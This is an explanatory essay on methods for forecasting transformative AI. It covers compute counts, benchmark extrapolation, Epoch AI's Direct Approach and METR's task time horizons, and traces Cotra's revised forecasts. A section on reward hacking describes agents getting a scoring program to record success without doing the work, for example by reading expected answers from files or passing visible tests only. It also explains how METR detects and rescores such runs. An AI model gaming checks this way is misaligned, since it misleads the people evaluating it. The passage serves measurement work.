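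He expected the next large gain to come from letting models think for longer. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, the equivalent of a few minutes. A working week would take about 240,000 tokens, and several months would take millions, roughly 4 OOM more than GPT-4 managed. To convert this into training compute, he used a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOM more computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. At that rate, 4 OOM of extra thinking would equal a little over 3 OOM of training, about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That rate may not apply to most work, which lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Hex.

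Reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought before answering, soon tested this idea. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) tried to express their gain as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. For a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, it fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from pre-training compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided that by the compute actually used to pre-train the base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as its likely base model, GPT-4o, would have with about nine times the pre-training compute. Across several benchmarks and models, the central estimate of the gain was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x, while reasoning training probably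 added less than 20% to training compute.

So unhobbling can be counted in OOMs, but the number depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest thinking budget, gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. The gains are probably largest on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so a figure based on benchmarks may overstate the gains on other tasks.

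About half of Claude's gain came from training and the other half from thinking longer when answering. The second half requires more compute with each use, since extended thinking multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20. Adding 1 OOM for reasoning to the count of training compute would hide this extra compute.

The curve attributes all of the improvement between models in a family to compute, although newer models also have better pre-training algorithms. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and probably understates the gain from reasoning. The method also needs several models with known compute from the same developer, and the researchers had enough data for only two families, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. For Anthropic's, they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

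### What the school-age comparison measures

Even with a perfect count of OOMs, Aschenbrenner could forecast what AI can do in 2027 only by assuming that equal OOMs bring equal gains in ability. He supports this assumption with scaling laws, which have held over many orders of magnitude. But scaling laws describe prediction error, with each further OOM removing a similar percentage of the avoidable error that remains. They don't measure how much a given reduction helps with a particular job. He replies that scores on practical tests also improve smoothly, and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". A forecaster who chooses the graph after seeing the results can describe past progress well, but it is harder to know in advance which graph will suit an ability that no model has yet shown.

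Aschenbrenner measures ability by school level: GPT-2 is a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student. He calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but thinks they are informative. The labels rest on different kinds of evidence. He based GPT-2's label on its occasionally writing a few plausible sentences, when it could barely count to five. He based GPT-4's mainly on exams, on which it beat most high school students. Exams test short answers to well-defined questions. By his own account, GPT-4 could not stay on track beyond a few minutes' worth of reasoning, whereas a good student can work on a project for weeks.

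Even if we take the labels literally, the steps are uneven. GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2 OOM, nearly all of it physical compute. GPT-3 to GPT-4 took between 2.5 and 4 OOM, because that step includes all of the algorithmic gain. Aschenbrenner also remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child. A child takes about 13 years to get from preschool to the end of high school, and AI took four. Another 13 years would bring the student to about 30, the age of a newly qualified researcher. This comparison makes his forecast intuitively compelling, but the data don't show that going from student to researcher takes as many OOMs as going from preschool to student.

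Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a shortage of data could also break the link between compute and capability. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, holds only about 30 trillion once duplicates are removed. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. If developers cannot find better data or learn more from what they have, more compute will bring smaller improvements. He sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls, though he expects companies to solve the problem.

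### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Four years earlier, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden had tried to replace impressions with test scores. He used OpenAI's published results for eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3. The benchmarks covered 11 kinds of task, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best possible performance as 1. He then plotted them against the models' prediction error and used OpenAI's scaling laws to work out how much compute a lower error would take.

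Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and preferred the latter as a median guess. Near-perfect scores appeared to require at least 3 OOM more compute than GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 5 to 6 OOM would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce this to $1 billion to $10 billion within a decade. He expected a system with such scores to automate jobs like customer service and routine assistance, but probably not most of the economy.

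Unlike Cotra's approach, this one can be checked as new models appear. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, which roughly continued the trend. But the conversion from compute to prediction error was already out of date, because DeepMind researchers had found in the *Chinchilla* study that developers were training models that were too large on too little data. They concluded that data should grow in proportion to parameters, whereas under OpenAI's earlier rule it grew only as parameters to the power of about 0.7.

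The correction made Finnveden's extrapolation more optimistic, because a developer could now reach a given level of performance with less compute, but it made Cotra's neural network anchors more pessimistic, because a network of the brain-like size they assume now needed more data. When Finnveden put the new rule into his copy of Cotra's model, the median requirement for those anchors rose by about 2.5 OOM.

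Benchmarks were the other weak point. Their designers often remove questions that existing models can answer, so a benchmark's difficulty depends on when it was made. Scores on arithmetic and word unscrambling stayed near zero for the smaller models and then rose quickly, which an extrapolation from the early points would have missed. None of the tests came close to measuring the limits of human ability, and Finnveden thought that perfect scores would be little evidence of skill at long-term planning or original research. A benchmark also stops being useful for forecasting once models reach the top score, and progress toward it can be fast. The best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high school competition problems, in 2021 and 50% a year later, far more than professional forecasters had expected.

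### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, objected in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that Cotra's model has many adjustable inputs and predicts no intermediate milestones, so nobody can test it on past data. Their alternative, which became known as the Direct Approach, derives the compute required for human-level work from scaling laws alone. If an expert cannot tell a model's work from a competent person's, the model must be at least as competent as that person. But a model can be competent without producing humanlike work, just as a program can play brilliant chess that looks nothing like a human's. The compute needed for indistinguishable work is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level work.

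The scaling law gives a model's prediction error as *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms, the excess error, measure how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model from a person. The smaller the excess error, the more text the judge has to read. Human judges notice less than an ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the amount of text by a *slowdown factor*.

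With its central values, Epoch AI's interactive version assumes that a model would be transformative if an expert needed about 21,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical scientific paper, to tell its text from a human's. It also assumes that human judges are 53 times slower than an ideal one. An ideal judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 natural-log units of evidence on average, so the model's excess error must fall to 1.76 × 53 ÷ 21,000, or about 0.0044 per token. Using the central scaling-law values and 2023 algorithms, the minimum training compute for this is about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

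Because this is an upper bound, Epoch AI moved the estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in 2023, by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude between them by 5/7. This lowers the example to about 10³² FLOP. Using this estimate and projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the interactive model gave a median date of 2029 for TAI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 57% chance by 2030.

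The calculation is sensitive to its least certain inputs. With the exponents that Epoch AI uses, a tenfold increase in the slowdown factor raises the requirement by about 6.5 OOM. The middle 70% of the factor's distribution runs from about 10 to 290, which shifts the result by more than 9 OOM. These values came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor with an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word until they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The scaling law is another weak point because it has to hold many OOMs beyond any model trained at the time, and for scientific work as well as ordinary internet text.

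The model was also sensitive to growth rates, though less than to its assumptions about the compute requirement. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, it still implied TAI by 2070 when given the tournament forecasters' figures for spending and algorithms, although those forecasters put the probability of TAI by then below 20%. Barnett's own forecast was also later than the model's 2029 median. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), he gave a 47% chance of TAI before 2043. Replying to comments on that article, he centred his estimate of the requirement on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gave a standard deviation of about 3 OOM.

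Barnett's estimate provides a check on Aschenbrenner's forecast that doesn't rely on comparing models to students. Adding five OOM to GPT-4's training compute gives between 8 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2023 terms. If Barnett's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 25% to 30% chance that this is enough for TAI. An AI researcher is a narrower target than TAI and might need less. Even so, someone can accept Aschenbrenner's entire count and still think AGI by 2027 is unlikely.

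### What replaced the count

Forecasters now mostly measure ability directly and extrapolate the results over time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that progress remains visible after models master any one test. Others extrapolate METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and records which ones AI agents can finish. Aschenbrenner's comparison of tokens with hours of human thought was a rough version of the same idea, but he assumed the conversion rate.

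## How a task time horizon is measured

METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, then estimates the length at which an AI agent's chance of success falls to a given level. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

The hours in a time horizon are always the hours a person would need for the task. When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can run without supervision, and it is also different from Cotra's horizon length.

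Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a similar scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a *t-AGI* if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts given time *t* per task. A one-month AGI, for example, would beat most experts on most tasks if they had a month for each. Ngo's standard is much broader than METR's because it covers most kinds of mental work, but he did not turn it into a test. METR made its version measurable mainly by limiting it to technical work that a computer can check.

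### Tasks and human times

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, and its second, Time Horizon 1.1 from January 2026, has 228. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity problems. The tasks come from RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), HCAST (a larger collection of technical tasks) and a group of very short software tasks. The shortest take a person seconds, and the longest more than a day of work.

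Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR wants the tasks to be self-contained, so that neither the person nor the agent needs prior knowledge of a company's history or code. It likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows a project would often be faster, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert takes in a normal job.

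A long task also has to be one piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR wants, since each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it explained that it used task length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

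METR's contractors get largely the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one, two and four hours give an estimate of two hours. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale and gives less weight to one unusually slow person than an ordinary average.

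For many tasks, METR has no usable measurement of how long a human takes, because too few people succeeded or nobody tried. It then uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### Running the agents and fitting the curve

A model needs surrounding software, called a scaffold, to use a computer. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, picks one and fixes obvious faults. It then starts six independent runs on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model can produce. Reviewers check whether the agent hit either limit and whether it cheated, and METR changes the scores where necessary. The work usually takes one to two weeks.

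The result is a table of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to it, which is an S-shaped curve that turns a task's length into a probability of success:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when p is 50%. α describes the agent's general ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles, since the formula uses the base-2 logarithm of time. METR estimates α and β separately for each agent.

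METR groups tasks that are variations on one another into families. If every task counted equally, a large family could dominate the fit. METR therefore weights each family by the square root of its size, so a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a task on its own.

Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, so log₂(t₅₀) = α / β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39, and rearranging gives the relation between the two horizons:

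**t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39 / β)**

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On the first suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The ratio is 289 ÷ 27, or about 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope β of about 0.41.

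With that slope, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third, so raising the odds from even to 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) takes more than three halvings. If β were 2 instead, each doubling would reduce the odds by 86%, and the 80% horizon would be about three hours. A 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, a ratio of 6, imply an intermediate slope of 0.54.

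The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 also gives its chances at other lengths:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The agent, whose horizon is nearly five hours, fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and would complete about a fifth of tasks that take a working week if the curve held that far. The horizon therefore doesn't separate the tasks the agent can do from those it can't.

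By the same arithmetic, the 99% horizon on this curve would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, saying that measuring it would need many very short tasks and that a few broken ones could change the result. The 80% horizon has a milder version of this problem, because it depends on the curve's slope as well as its position.

### What a 50% chance means

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always completes half of two-hour tasks and always fails the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's results fall in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

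Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If the runs were independent and the logistic curve were right, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so METR learns less from a second run than from a new task of the same length. Running the agents more often therefore can't make up for having few long tasks.

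The curve also doesn't show whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a task. It compares different tasks, and an eight-hour task may need harder ideas than a one-hour task as well as more time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examined this question using METR's published data on more than 65,000 runs across the two suites. It concluded that horizon curves cannot settle the question, but that repeated runs on the same task can, under assumptions such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. A forecaster therefore shouldn't read an hourly failure rate from the curve and compound it over a month.

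The logistic curve is also chosen for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. This agreement supports the ranking of the models more than it supports the exact length of a horizon, such as whether it is three hours or six.

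### The trend line

METR turns separate horizons into a trend by plotting them against release dates. It draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons of models that were at the frontier when they came out:

**log₂(h) = a + d / D**

In this formula, h is the horizon, d is the release date in days and D is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. On the first suite, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months.

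METR's 2025 analysis used models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The best of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbolic one, in which growth keeps accelerating until the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

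METR also considered an S-shaped trend, which would eventually level off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but one may still exist. Likewise, the poor fit of the hyperbolic curve up to March 2025 doesn't rule out faster growth afterwards.

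### What changed when METR replaced the suite

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the first suite. Some of the changes, in minutes of human time, were large:

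| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but older models went down and recent ones went up, and this makes the trend steeper. Repeating the calculation for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the new figures gives 5.9 doublings in the same 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR's own fits, which use all the frontier models, changed in the same direction:

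| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures from 2019 match partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new line uses their old values. In the other rows, starting the line later shortens the doubling time on both suites, which suggests that growth sped up. Changing the tasks shortens it by about another fifth, although the models haven't changed. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the suites therefore measure slightly different things.

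The change of testing software had a smaller effect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found that both models succeeded significantly more often in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them better. A measured horizon therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that limits the size of a fitted curve's coefficients. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat. If a model succeeds on most of the suite, its 50% point lies towards the long end, and a flatter curve moves that point to even longer tasks. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's March research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The January values above predate the correction.

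### The ceiling at 16 hours

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If an agent completed every task, the data would show that its horizon was longer than the longest task, but not how much longer. The first suite was already short of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the suite's horizon estimates took people eight hours or less.

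Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to the limit. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein, a METR researcher, had warned that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

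The interval covers a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval on the first suite was already 21 hours, more than four times the central estimate. Time Horizon 1.1 reduced this ratio to 2.3, and the improvement was not greater because the curve's slope is shallow. On the first-suite curve above, Opus 4.5 has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Shifting the curve until that chance is 50% raises the horizon from under five hours to eight. Those seven percentage points are equivalent to one of the 14 long tasks in that suite. A single task would move the real fit less, because the curve also has to fit the shorter tasks, but results on a few long tasks still have a large influence.

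On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe the Mythos Preview measurement as the last point on the original chart. METR had not published horizons for some other prominent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It says that it has limited capacity and that its list is not a complete record of the strongest models. The trend line therefore had the fewest and least reliable points among the most capable models, where forecasters most wanted to extend it.

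### Errors in the human times

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. An estimator who has never seen anyone finish a task may be badly wrong about how long it takes. Even for the measured tasks, METR's calculation treats the average of a few people's times as exact.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the estimated horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. For Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 320 minutes, that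 gives a range of about 2.3 to 12 hours.

A constant percentage error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double, but the models would still improve at the same rate. Only a percentage error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend.

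Dropping failed attempts may cause such an error. People who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished it, so the recorded time is too short, and people presumably fail more often on harder tasks. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, though the doubling time stayed within the same 10%. The post also raises the possibility, which its author could not test, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those people would finish sooner than typical ones, so METR would have understated the length of the long tasks, and the horizons of recent models would be too low relative to those of older models.

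Witkin criticizes the human data more harshly in *Against the METR graph*, calling METR's contractors an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. About four attempts per task is a small number, and graduates of leading universities aren't typical programmers. But if the sample is uniformly too fast, that mostly affects the level of the horizons, so Witkin's objection is strong against a literal reading of "five hours" but weaker against using only the growth rate.

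### Reward hacking

An agent *reward hacks* when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work the task's designers intended. It might find the expected answer in a file, or write code that passes the visible tests and does nothing else. Human contractors could cheat too, but METR's agents attempt each task many times and with every new model, so one of them is likely to find a weakness in the scoring eventually.

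METR searches the runs for hacks with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. It also removed or rewrote some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were easy to hack, had confusing instructions or contained scoring errors. Reviewers must still judge whether a clever shortcut counts as a hack. Their decisions matter most for the longest tasks, because each one strongly affects a strong model's horizon. Unnoticed hacks make the horizon too high, but counting hacked runs as failures may make it too low, because an agent that had been unable to cheat might have solved the task properly.

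### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On the trend line, every doubling counts as the same amount of progress, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to sixteen. METR's logistic curve similarly assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1.

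They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from who answered what correctly. Their preferred model bases each task's difficulty on the time it takes humans, its family and a component specific to that task. It uses a flexible curve that can only rise with time, rather than a straight line. It also accounts for the agreement between repeated runs.

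The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are only slightly harder for AI. A model that can do three-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks as reliably, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, predicting each group's results from models fitted to the other four, and scoring the predictions in 12 ways. Their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and for some of these the new horizon lies outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest AI models, the curves nearly coincide.

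So the finding hardly changes the horizons of recent models, but it affects the past trend that forecasters extrapolate. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. A doubling time calculated from 2023 or 2024 onward includes the easy stretch, so some of the rapid growth may reflect the tasks rather than faster improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

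They also found that METR's published horizons track overall ability surprisingly well. Their model estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and they match those horizons more closely than their own improved ones. METR's straight-line method may therefore have measured ability on the suite well, but been less accurate about the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That would suit forecasters who want to know how fast AI is improving, but it would be less useful to those who need to know when AI will manage a month-long project.

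Extrapolating the trend to longer tasks requires the relation between human time and difficulty to hold well beyond the tasks METR has tested, which go up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should stay close to a straight line. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons could jump by a factor of four with little improvement in ability. If they are much harder, the trend could slow even if models keep improving as fast as before.

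### The November 2026 update

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but lagged on tasks that call for judgement.

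Newsroom America describes the earlier chart as showing a doubling every four months. That matches the 131 days METR found for models since 2023, rather than the seven months in the 2025 analysis, so the figure already reflects the choice of a later starting point. The longer tasks address the shortage that caused the 16-hour ceiling, but Newsroom America describes their length as an estimate, and METR also estimated the length of most of the long tasks in its January suite. Paying several skilled people to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail, so timing people on the tasks gets harder as horizons grow.

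## Why forecasters changed method

METR published its first time-horizon measurements in March 2025, and within weeks forecasters were using them to estimate when AI would fully automate programming. Forecasters who already had a compute model took longer to switch. Cotra has published forecasts based on compute and on time horizons, and her revisions show what she thought was wrong with each method.

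### Cotra's forecasts from 2020 to 2026

| When | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 |
| 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, median about 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| 14 January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon METR reports by the end of 2026 | 24 hours (20th percentile 15, 80th about 40) |
| By early March 2026 | The same | over 100 hours |

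Cotra was still using the compute model in 2022, when she moved her median ten years earlier. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. That change implies she thought what she had learned in the previous two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Much of the change in Ajeya Cotra's forecast came from a lower estimate of the compute required. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the remaining work. For example, if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made it ten times as productive, it would need only one.

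This narrower job might not require learning new skills as quickly as people do, which had been her main reason for assuming a long training horizon. She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. The short-horizon anchor had a typical horizon of 32 seconds, so the new one needs about 1.5 orders of magnitude less compute. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. She corrected that starting point but kept the same yearly rate of improvement.

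She admitted that the model gave her little idea of what AI would be able to do in the next few years. She compared the problem to asking how well a mouse would program if breeders had selected mice for programming for thousands of years. As a result, she had not followed specific abilities closely, and she was unsure how much to change her forecast when some benchmark scores rose faster than professional forecasters had expected.

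By 2026 Cotra was extrapolating measured trends. On 14 January she published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's longest reported time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. Her forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is close to what you get by adding a year's growth at the recent rate, 15.5 points, to the top score of 154.

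She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. She defined full automation as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she called arbitrary.

Anyone can score forecasts like these within a year, which was not possible with a median of 2050. Cotra made a similar set for 2025 and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast.

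For 2026, Cotra instead underestimated progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On the seven-month doubling trend, getting from five hours to 12 should have taken about nine months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 March, Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative.

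By then she worked at METR and knew how noisy the 12-hour figure was, so she put more weight on which tasks agents could complete. METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours on METR's kind of task by the end of the year. Getting there from 12 hours in February would require the figure to double about every three and a half months.

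She had another reason not to rule out faster growth. A month-long software project is easy to divide among several people, while fixing one failing test is not. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, then agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length by dividing the work among themselves. According to the Planned Obsolescence post, this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even partly, horizons could soon grow much faster than the past trend. Her probability of full AI R&D automation in 2026 stayed at 10%, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out.

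In May, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours passed the low end of her January range, with seven months to go. Her 100-hour forecast is harder to score because it is far above what METR's suite could measure at the time.

Later in 2026 she also revised her milestones. In another Planned Obsolescence post she noted that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can double or triple their median. She proposed three thresholds for any sector of the economy:

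- *adequacy*, when machines could keep producing something, however slowly, without any humans;
- *parity*, when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans;
- *supremacy*, when removing the humans would increase output.

She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and thought it might already have done so. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that.

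### The AI Futures Project's reasons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained its choice of method in more detail than anyone else. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, already relied partly on METR's time horizons. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the group compared the main ways of forecasting AGI, which it loosely describes as AI that can do almost everything.

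The group thought that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had done well compared with their contemporaries, and it kept Cotra's idea of a requirement in effective compute. But it argued that by 2025 there was better evidence about the size of that requirement than a comparison with the brain. Forecasters could extrapolate benchmark performance until it reached the level they cared about, and the group considered METR's time-horizon suite the best benchmark for this.

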